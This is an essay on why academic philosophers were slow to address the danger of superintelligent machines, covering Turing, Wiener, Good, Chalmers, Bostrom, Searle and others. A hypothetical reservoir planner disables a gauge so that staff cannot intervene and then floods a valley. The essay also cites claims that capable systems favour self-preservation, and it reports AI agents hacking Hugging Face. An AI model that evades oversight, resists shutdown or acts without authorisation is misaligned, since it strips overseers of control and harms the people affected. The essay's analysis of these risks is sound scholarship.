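# Why academic philosophy was slow to take up the danger of machine intelligence, and how that began to change in 2011–2013

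## The claim that intelligent machines are dangerous, and how few philosophers had discussed it by 2010

Philosophers have argued since at least 1950 about whether a machine could think. In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the worry that machines might come to outdo people at most things, that people might then lose control of them, and that the result might be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Two more mathematicians, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, gave reasons for this worry over the next fifteen years. Academic philosophers wrote very little about the danger, though they wrote a great deal about whether machines could think. As late as 2010, most discussion of the danger took place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent American group. The philosopher David Chalmers,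 a research group at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge began to change this between about 2011 and 2013.

Some regard philosophers' long silence as a serious lapse in a discipline that is supposed to ask hard questions early. Others think philosophers were sensible to leave alone a speculation that nobody could test.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing's warning takes up only a few sentences of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme whose regular panel included the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip us. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, and he pointed to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, whose people have destroyed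 their machines for fear of being overtaken by them. He did not say what the machines would do once they had control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, Turing thought, we should as a species "feel greatly humbled". He called this a "new danger", though the harm he described there was to human pride.

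Wiener supplied the missing explanation of how a machine might do great harm without anyone wanting it to. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was the learning program for checkers (draughts). After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics its programmer might not have foreseen.

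Wiener argued that speed is part of the problem. People can in principle work out what a machine is doing, but perhaps only long after it has finished. An off switch does not solve this, because the person at the switch has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the muscles send the brain no signals about the body's position.

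Wiener also warned that people may give a machine the wrong purpose. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was a learning machine in charge of "push-button war". Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

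Wiener thought machines were dangerous even if they were no cleverer than their owners, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time. But he believed that greater ability would make the danger worse. He wrote that a slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He expected the same conflict with machines.

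Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took up machines that surpass people altogether. In a report that he wrote six years before his better-known paper, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. The outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into the form that later writers quote. Laid out in steps, it runs:

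1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
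5. So once people have built the first ultraintelligent machine, they need never invent anything again, on one condition: the machine must be docile enough to explain to them how they can control it.

Step 3 follows more or less from the definition, but step 4 needs the further assumption that each gain in intelligence adds enough skill at design to produce the next gain. Good did not defend this assumption in the passage, and he took for granted that somebody would build the first machine. The danger appears only in the proviso at the end of step 5. The first four steps contain no premise about the machine's goals, and Good gave no argument that it would be disobedient. He named a condition and left open whether people could meet it. Wiener's article partly fills that gap by explaining how a machine can go wrong by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. Together, the two arguments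 raise the worry that people may get the machine's purpose slightly wrong and then have no chance to correct it.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built, so he was not simply an alarmist. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". James Barrat complained in Gizmodo that people who quote the famous paragraph almost always drop both this opening sentence and the proviso about docility. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the proviso in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but the two texts through which many philosophers first met the argument cut it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends the quotation at "need ever make", as does Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. A reader who knew Good only from these quotations would have found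 an argument about how fast machines might improve, without the question of control. Chalmers did raise the dangers himself three pages later, where he mentioned an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines.

When Good stated the proviso in 1965, he also remarked that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction. The remark stayed accurate for decades.

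### The vocabulary, and three questions that people confuse

Chalmers's paper gave philosophers a set of terms that most later discussion has kept. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine falls somewhere in the upper part of this scale.

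Chalmers found people using "singularity" loosely for any rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite limit. The laws of physics rule this out. A faster machine is also not necessarily more intelligent, so this "speed explosion" could happen without Good's intelligence explosion, or the other way round. Chalmers used "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion.

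Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" for this kind of danger in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. By this definition, it would also be an existential catastrophe if people survived but machines permanently closed off everything worth hoping for.

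These terms help separate three questions that the literature often runs together: whether machines can think, whether they can outperform people, and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Turing raised all three together when he wrote, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," and then asked where that would leave us. But answering one question does not settle the others. The checkers program outperformed its programmer, but one need not believe that it thought or that it threatened anybody. Wiener's war machine could destroy a country without thinking in any rich sense, and without being better than people at anything except the speed at which it fought. A machine might even be conscious and harmless.

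Most philosophers who have written about whether machines can think have treated it as a question about consciousness or understanding. Whether machines can outperform people is a separate question about their abilities, and whether they cause a catastrophe depends on what they actually do, and so on their purposes, their speed and what people have allowed them to control. Chalmers made the separation explicit by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He reasoned that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". If he was right, a philosopher could reject machine consciousness entirely and still have to answer the question of danger. A sceptic who denied that machines could ever match human performance would have a stronger reply to Good,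 though not to Wiener.

### What philosophers had written by 2010

Chalmers gave the most direct testimony that academics had neglected the subject. He wrote that one might expect the singularity to interest academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers greatly, but that "in practice, this has not been the case". Good's article had gone largely unappreciated in its time, and the later discussion had taken place mostly outside universities. Chalmers called the academic resistance "a shame" and suggested that the idea's highly speculative flavour was perhaps responsible.

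In a footnote, he named four academics as exceptions: Bostrom, for papers from 1998 and 2003; the economist Robin Hanson, for a paper from 2008; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for one from 2005; and the roboticist Hans Moravec, for work from 1988 and 1998, including the book *Mind Children*. Of the four, only Bostrom worked as a philosopher. Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had more recently run several relevant activities.

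At least one other philosopher, John Leslie, had come close to the subject in *The End of the World*, his 1996 book on the science and ethics of human extinction. Chalmers reasonably left it out of his footnote, which covered discussions of the singularity, since Leslie's subject was extinction from any cause. Bostrom included it in a note on how rare scholarly treatments of existential risk or human extinction were. His other examples were an article of his own from 2002, one by Jason Matheny from 2007 and a book by Willard Wells from 2009. He also listed six recent works on global catastrophic risks more broadly. Only Bostrom appears both in Chalmers's list and in the list of works on extinction.

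Chalmers and Awret may have exaggerated the neglect. Chalmers had a reason to stress it, since he wanted the subject to be taken seriously, and he introduced his list with "include", so he did not claim that it was complete. His complaint also covered AI researchers and cognitive scientists, so philosophers were no worse than they were in this respect. Awret, who edited the symposium, likewise wrote that until recently the subject had been less popular with philosophers than with mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists. But he was introducing Chalmers's paper and quoted its complaint at length, so his account is hardly independent. Still, anyone who thinks the two men exaggerated could refute them by citing the books and articles they missed, and the symposium, with more than twenty commentaries from several disciplines, was an obvious place to do so.

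### Bostrom's count of papers

Bostrom's 2013 article contains a bar chart comparing the number of academic papers on four topics, labelled "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The counts come from an August 2012 search of Scopus, a large database made up mostly of journal literature. Bostrom printed no figures on the bars, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, gives the values as 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

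The chart became well known, but it is weak evidence about philosophers and machines. None of its bars concerns artificial intelligence, and Scopus covers every science, so the count does not separate philosophers' work from that of biologists or engineers. Bostrom gave the database and the month, but did not explain whether he had searched titles, abstracts or whole texts, or why he had chosen these three comparisons. A phrase search also misses papers on nuclear winter or asteroid impacts that never use the words "human extinction", and it could include psychology papers on "human extinction learning", which is about how people lose a conditioned fear. Bostrom conceded part of this in a note acknowledging a great deal of academic literature on individual existential risks.

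Even if the low count is accurate, comparing it with counts for other topics may not prove much. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mocked a version of the comparison that included dung beetles and snowboarding. It called the complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", because any topic that exists will find somebody to make it a life's work. That is a fair criticism of the comparison. Entomologists can collect dung beetles, breed them and publish on each species, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how important anyone thinks dung beetles are. The criticism does less to weaken the simpler point that very few people were writing about human extinction as such, since a few dozen papers across all the sciences is a small number under any comparison.

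The chart also stops in August 2012. For the years since, *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars ought to study existential risk, describes a field that was still relatively small but had grown considerably, especially over the preceding ten years. It had hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding. That description includes no count, and it covers every kind of existential risk and researchers from every discipline, so it doesn't show how much of the growth happened in philosophy departments.

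### What the surveys of philosophers asked

The questions philosophers ask one another are another sign of what they consider part of their field. Chalmers and David Bourget have twice surveyed philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. For the first survey, in November 2009, PhilPapers reported 3,226 respondents, of whom 1,803 were philosophy faculty members or held doctorates. *What philosophers believe today* (Hicks 2013) reproduced the list of thirty questions, which opens with a priori knowledge, abstract objects and aesthetic value. None was about machines. The closest were a question on zombies, imaginary beings physically like us but without consciousness, and one on whether a person would survive a trip through a teletransporter.

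The second survey, in 2020, was much larger. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists a hundred questions, forty for all participants and sixty that each went to a sixth of them. Three dealt with machine minds. One asked whether anything understands in the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules. Another asked whether mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, results in "survival" or "death". The third asked respondents to select the groups they believed had some conscious members. The draft list in Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers* included adult humans, cats, fish, particles, current AI systems and future AI systems. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) confirms that future AI systems remained on the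 final list.

By 2020 the list included questions about machines, but they all concerned understanding, consciousness or personal identity. Neither survey included a question about whether machines might be dangerous. The organisers knew of the issue, since Chalmers had spoken at a Singularity Summit in the year of the first survey and had published his paper a decade before the second. He and Bourget probably wanted questions on which philosophers across the discipline already had recognisable positions. PhilPapers (2020) describes many rounds of suggestions and feedback on the new list, a process that favours familiar debates. The surveys are therefore decent evidence of what philosophers shared as common ground, but poor evidence of what individual philosophers were working on.

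### The sequence from 2005 to 2014

- **2005:** Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.
- **2009:** Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York. In November he and Bourget ran the first PhilPapers survey.
- **2010:** Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the Tucson consciousness conference and published his paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
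- **2011:** The philosopher Vincent Müller held the first conference on the "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki.
- **2012:** The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to commentaries on Chalmers's paper. At Cambridge the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).
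- **2013:** Bostrom's article with the count of papers appeared in *Global Policy* in February. Müller brought the PT-AI conference to Oxford later in the year.
- **2014:** Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length treatment of the danger.

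## Arguments that machines cannot think, and whether they bear on danger

Before 2010, philosophers interested in computers were already arguing about whether a computer could have a mind. Turing's 1950 paper in the journal *Mind* had started that argument, and the best-known replies include those by J. R. Lucas (1961), Hubert Dreyfus (1972), John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981). It takes a further assumption to conclude from any of these replies that a machine without a mind can't be dangerous, though a reader persuaded by one might easily have drawn that conclusion. The assumption depends on the reply, because Lucas and Dreyfus wrote about things machines cannot do, while Searle and Block wrote about what a machine might lack even if it could do everything.

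### Lucas and Dreyfus on what machines cannot do

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built his case on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Take any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic. Gödel found a way to construct a formula in it that amounts to the statement "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would have proved something false, which a consistent system cannot do. So the formula is unprovable, and since that is exactly what it states, it is true. Lucas argued from there:

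1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a mind can do, and minds are not machines.

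One can build a second machine that accepts the first machine's formula, but the second machine has a Gödel formula of its own. Most of the dispute has been over step 3. To know that the formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and people may not be consistent themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings are inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them.

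Even if Lucas was right, his argument implies very little about danger. He granted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and that the question it cannot answer is a niggling one. He said he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. A machine that cannot assert one peculiar formula of arithmetic could still design weapons, or better machines.

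Near the end of the paper, Lucas came close to the problem of control. Turing had suggested that machines above a certain complexity might behave in quite new ways. Lucas accepted that such a machine might begin to have a mind of its own, once it was "no longer entirely predictable and entirely docile". But then, he wrote, it would no longer count as a machine, and its builders would have created a mind, much as parents do. Four years later, Good made the benefits of an ultraintelligent machine conditional on its docility. Lucas treated the loss of docility as a matter of definition and went on to free will, which he thought his argument had defended against mechanism.

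Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that there were limits to how well AI programs of his day could perform. People get by, he said, through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a given situation. Nobody can write all of this down as facts and rules, because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it, and so on. The programs had only explicit facts and rules to work with, so Dreyfus concluded that programs of that kind could not reach human intelligence.

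This argument bears on danger, because if machines are helpless outside narrow tasks, Good's ultraintelligent machine will never be built and there will be no intelligence explosion. But Wiener's examples still hold. His war machine needs to be good only at war games, and the bottle factory goes bankrupt because its program can't tell when to stop. A machine with a poor sense of context may be less able to outwit people, but it is no safer in charge of something important.

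Chalmers answered Lucas and Dreyfus together, arguing that the idea of an intelligence explosion does not require that the machine be a classical computer, "or even that it be a computational system at all". Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without symbols and rules, for instance through networks of simple connected units. If so, people might build artificial systems that work the same way. Lucas had in effect conceded this point when he allowed that people might construct a mind out of valves and relays. The physicist Roger Penrose thought the brain relied on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Chalmers replied that engineers might one day exploit those processes too.

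The remaining objection is that the brain is not mechanical, or that something non-physical affects its behaviour in ways nobody could reproduce. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not regard the matter as settled. He showed in his reply to Dreyfus that Dreyfus had given no reason to think human-level machines impossible, but a philosopher who read Dreyfus in the 1970s could still reasonably conclude that nobody was close to building one. Dreyfus pressed this doubt about timing further when he later criticised the field's forecasts.

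### Searle and Block on what a capable machine might lack

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle distinguished two claims about computers. "Weak AI" is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle attacked only strong AI.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside, who know Chinese, pass in symbols, and he uses the rule book to decide which symbols to pass back. In the version he wrote for Scientific American in 1990, the rule book is so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running the program isn't enough to produce understanding. The general argument has three premises: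 programs are purely formal (they sort symbols by shape), minds have contents (their thoughts are about things), and formal operations alone do not add up to content. It follows that no program is sufficient for a mind. He thought that brains produce understanding through their particular biological causal powers.

The room in the Chinese room story is assumed to perform perfectly, so the story can't give any reason to expect that machines will perform badly. Suppose the people outside ask how to break into a bank's computers. If a Chinese-speaking expert could tell them, so could the room, and the bank would lose its money whichever of them answered.

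Block made the same separation with a different example. He argued against the idea that anything able to hold a sensible conversation is intelligent. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so in principle programmers could list all the sensible ones in advance. A machine could then find a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and give its next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length without working anything out. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

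Nobody could build the whole table. With only ten sensible replies at each of a hundred turns, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But chess programs do use small tables of this kind for endings with only a few pieces on the board. The program looks up the position and plays the best move without error, and its opponent loses as surely as to a player who had thought about it. Block's argument, like Searle's, concerns something a machine could lack without behaving any differently.

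Chalmers disagreed with Searle, and thought that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind too. But he didn't need to win that dispute, because he measured intelligence by behaviour alone. Huw Price later took a similar approach, advising people to ask what intelligence does.

### A planner that understands nothing

Suppose a power company uses a program to run the gates of a reservoir. The program does not understand what a river is, but it has a numerical model of the water, the turbines and the price of electricity, and a model of the staff fitted to years of logs. It generates possible plans for the week, estimates what each would earn, and carries out the one with the highest estimate.

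A normal release of water earns 100. A full release at peak prices would earn 160 but flood the valley. According to the logs, when the river alarm sounds, the staff shut the gates by hand nine times out of ten, and the plan then earns only 40. The program can also schedule the river gauge for maintenance, which silences the alarm and lowers the chance that the staff step in to one in ten.

| Plan | Expected earnings |
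| --- | --- |
| Normal release | 100 |
| Full release | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 160 = 52 |
| Gauge off, then full release | 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 160 = 148 |

The program takes the gauge offline and floods the valley. A person who did this would be guilty of deceit, but the program has only compared three numbers, and the result is the same whether or not Searle is right about understanding. If the planner were replaced by a table like Block's that lists the best plan for every state of the reservoir, the valley would still flood.

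The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). A system maximising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. In the example, the score left out the dryness of the valley. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will favour keeping itself running and gathering resources, because both help with its task.

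The example also depends on the company's choices to let the program control the gauge and to include the staff in the program's model. If the program had been unable to control the gauge, it would have chosen the normal release. If its model had left out the staff, it would have chosen the full release but left the alarm working, and nine times out of ten the staff would have shut the gates. The damage is also only one flooded valley, so someone who fears human extinction has to argue that people will build planners with far wider models and far more control. That claim is about ability and what people will do, not about the nature of the mind.

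### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle made the step from mindlessness to safety explicit in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books under the title *What Your Computer Can't Know*. He argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is a real psychological event, whereas a pocket calculator undergoes only electrical changes, which count as adding because conscious people interpret them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes this passage at length and dismisses it as a semantic quibble. Searle concluded from it that if nothing psychological is happening in a machine, the machine has no beliefs, desires or motives.

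Searle accepted that the right behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess. But he argued that if the worry is about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness. He concluded that computers rising up and killing us by themselves was "not a real danger", though he allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers, like fire and nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

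The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied before the issue's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he argued that the danger of artificial intelligence lies in how it behaves, whether or not it is conscious. Searle's own example of a computer that can fly an aeroplane supports Hibbard's point, because such a computer could also crash the plane.

Bostrom had not predicted malice. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, pointed out that he defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote, Bostrom disagreed with Searle by name about whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something), and added that the question seemed irrelevant to his book. Searle mentioned neither passage. MIRI had a stake in the dispute, but it gave page numbers that anyone could check. It also cited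 a real case of harm without malice, the faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström conceded the most to Searle. His paper *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* accepts the Chinese Room for the sake of argument but denies that it rules out an uprising. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström argued that such a duplicate would contain structures that function as desires without being real desires, which he called "z-desires", with the z standing for zombie. People form new desires, including terrible ones, so the duplicate would form new z-desires, and some of those might be terrible too.

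He also gave the simpler example of a chess program that tunes itself by rapidly playing against itself. It may come to favour doubling its rooks on a particular file, though no programmer told it to. Searle had written that "we design them to behave as if they had certain sorts of psychology", but nobody designed this as-if psychology. Searle could have withdrawn his admission about duplicates and claimed that unconscious machines will always be less capable, but the Chinese Room could not have supported that claim, because the room never gives a bad answer.

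Searle was partly right about motivation. There is no reason to expect a computer to resent people or to want power for its own sake, and he was right to be suspicious of sentences that begin "the machine will want". We know a good deal about how human desires are related and what people with a given desire are likely to do next. When we call a chess program eager to win, we are only summarising how it has behaved at chess, and we can't infer from that whether it would resist being switched off. Anyone who predicts that it would has to describe the mechanism, as the reservoir example did with the gauge and the model of the staff. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, allows for dangerous goals but gives no basis for predicting which goals a machine will have.

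MIRI also conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. If that were true and Searle were right about computers, they would be safe because they couldn't plan that well. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out, but it's a weak reason to be confident that computers are safe.

In a more recent case than Knight Capital, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident and reported on it in August 2026. As Greenblatt (2026) summarises it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report shows that AI agents can do unauthorised harm even though philosophers still dispute whether such agents understand anything, but it does not show that they could cause a catastrophe.

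### How much of the delay this explains

Searle's 2014 review shows that an eminent philosopher could argue in print that a machine is no danger because it has no mind. The review is weak evidence about the years before 2010, because by 2014 philosophers had already begun to discuss the danger. None of the four original arguments contains this inference, and Lucas and Searle both granted machines too much ability for it to hold.

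The debate about mind more plausibly caused delay by taking up philosophers' attention. In 1999 Searle reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He supposed for the sake of argument that we would soon have computers more "intelligent" than ourselves, and asked, "Then what?" He first took up Kurzweil's prediction that people would have themselves downloaded onto better hardware. Lucas had likewise turned to free will when he considered a machine that was no longer docile. The 2020 PhilPapers survey's questions about machines, which covered understanding, consciousness and uploading, fit the same pattern. Philosophers asked what computers could teach them about minds, and questions about control were not part of that subject.

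This can't be the whole explanation. If philosophers had ignored the danger because they thought machines could never think, those who disagreed should have taken it up early. Chalmers, for example, had answered Lucas and Penrose in 1995 and defended machine minds in a book the following year. He had been interested in such ideas since he was a student, but he credits the invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit with prompting him to think further about them. Chalmers also faulted AI researchers and cognitive scientists for neglecting the subject, though many of them had never accepted Searle's argument.

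Other people put the question of mind aside and still weren't alarmed. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, sent an angry letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but wrote that the pressing problem was what "our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". That is close to the question Chalmers wanted philosophers to ask, but Floridi had in mind ordinary devices "no cleverer than a toaster" that were taking over more and more tasks. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, was willing to imagine robots of superhuman intelligence but could not see why they would want to take over, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Wilks (2019), who worked on AI, thought that science fiction had helped to revive the idea. Someone who firmly believed in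 machine minds could share all these doubts, because they concern motives and plausibility.

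## Failed predictions and uncertain dates

Someone could accept that machines might think and still doubt that anyone alive would see a machine outdo people at most things. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, had written about how to make a conscious robot, so he had no objection in principle to machine minds. But in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he wrote that the singularity had the marks of an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a frightening punch line, and reminded readers of decades of AI hype.

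Dreyfus and Floridi defended similar doubts at greater length. All three men wrote after 2010, so their pieces are better evidence of what the doubts were than of how many philosophers those doubts had put off earlier. Dreyfus, however, had been attacking AI researchers' forecasts since 1965.

### Dreyfus on first steps

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus took up a phrase from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticised optimism about AI in the 1960s. A researcher gets a program to do some small part of what people do, and describes this as a first step towards a machine that can do all of it. But calling it a first step assumes that further steps lead from there to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. The climber may have overlooked a serious problem ahead.

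Dreyfus thought AI researchers had made this mistake from the beginning. In the 1960s, they looked for the features and rules that would turn rationalist philosophy into a research programme, which he thought doomed it to fail. He concluded that we have no reason to think we are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. He saw the excitement about the singularity as a kind of religion for materialists who do not want to grow old and die, and who hope to turn themselves into information.

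This is a good argument against anyone who infers superintelligence from a run of early successes. It also bears on Good, who assumed that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine. But a forecast with no good basis may still be true. If we can't tell whether present methods will lead to human-level machines, we can't be confident that they won't. The remarks on religion have even less force against the worry about danger, because people who expect machines to wipe us out are not comforting themselves with the prospect of eternal life.

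Dreyfus had earned some trust on this subject. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his early criticism as one of five famous predictions. *AI prediction case study 2* calls his 1965 claims "astoundingly prescient" and says he was right for the right reasons on points such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguity, though not on everything. A philosopher who had watched AI researchers miss their targets for forty years while Dreyfus explained why could reasonably have believed him again.

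Even so, one could accept much of what Dreyfus believed about the limits of computers and still worry. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, argued in 2015 that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties, but that even these limited machines may threaten humanity's existence.

### Floridi on what is merely possible

Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association in spring 2015. He wrote that "true AI", the kind found in films, such as HAL 9000, is "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible". He also went through how believers try to get from the possible to the probable.

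One argument is that a superintelligence could develop. Floridi agreed that this is logically possible, but so is inheriting $10 million from a relative you never heard of. A person who already feels unwell has a reason to think he could be sick tomorrow, and Floridi saw no comparable reason to expect a superintelligence.

Another way is to say only that *if* a superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. Floridi replied that this was "correct", but that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. This concedes a lot, because it is the claim Wiener and Bostrom had worked hardest to establish. Floridi's remaining disagreement with them is mainly about how likely a superintelligence is.

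He also attacked arguments from trends, borrowing a joke from The Economist. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014. If turkeys keep doubling in weight at that rate, roughly every seventy years, they will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential at first often slows and then stops, so we can't infer how powerful computers will eventually become from the fact that their power doubles every two years.

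These replies show only that believers had not proved their case. Floridi thought true AI implausible because we have no idea how to begin engineering it, especially because we understand so little about our own brains and intelligence. Floridi (2016) repeated the case for general readers in the Aeon essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*. He also mentioned problems that no algorithm can solve, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017). That adds little, since people may be unable to solve those problems either. The title of a later piece, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), shows that his opinion lasted.

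The claim that nobody knew how to begin was open to challenge even in 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about 2014, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman described the recent success of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on a great deal of data. He noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. AI researchers had not predicted this success, and many had given up on such networks. So engineers can have a method for decades without knowing what it will do, and they need not understand the brain first. Not knowing how to build something is therefore weak evidence that it is a long way off, though inferring that deep learning must lead to superintelligence would commit Dreyfus's fallacy.

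Floridi also offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. If one did, he promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates. The bet covered only the next three years, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have taken his side.

### Sixty years of predictions

The record of past forecasts gave philosophers a further reason for doubt. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examined that record using a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at FHI, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50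 per cent probability, and the median expert if the entry was a collection of expert opinions. He also had to use his judgement on phrases like "during this century".

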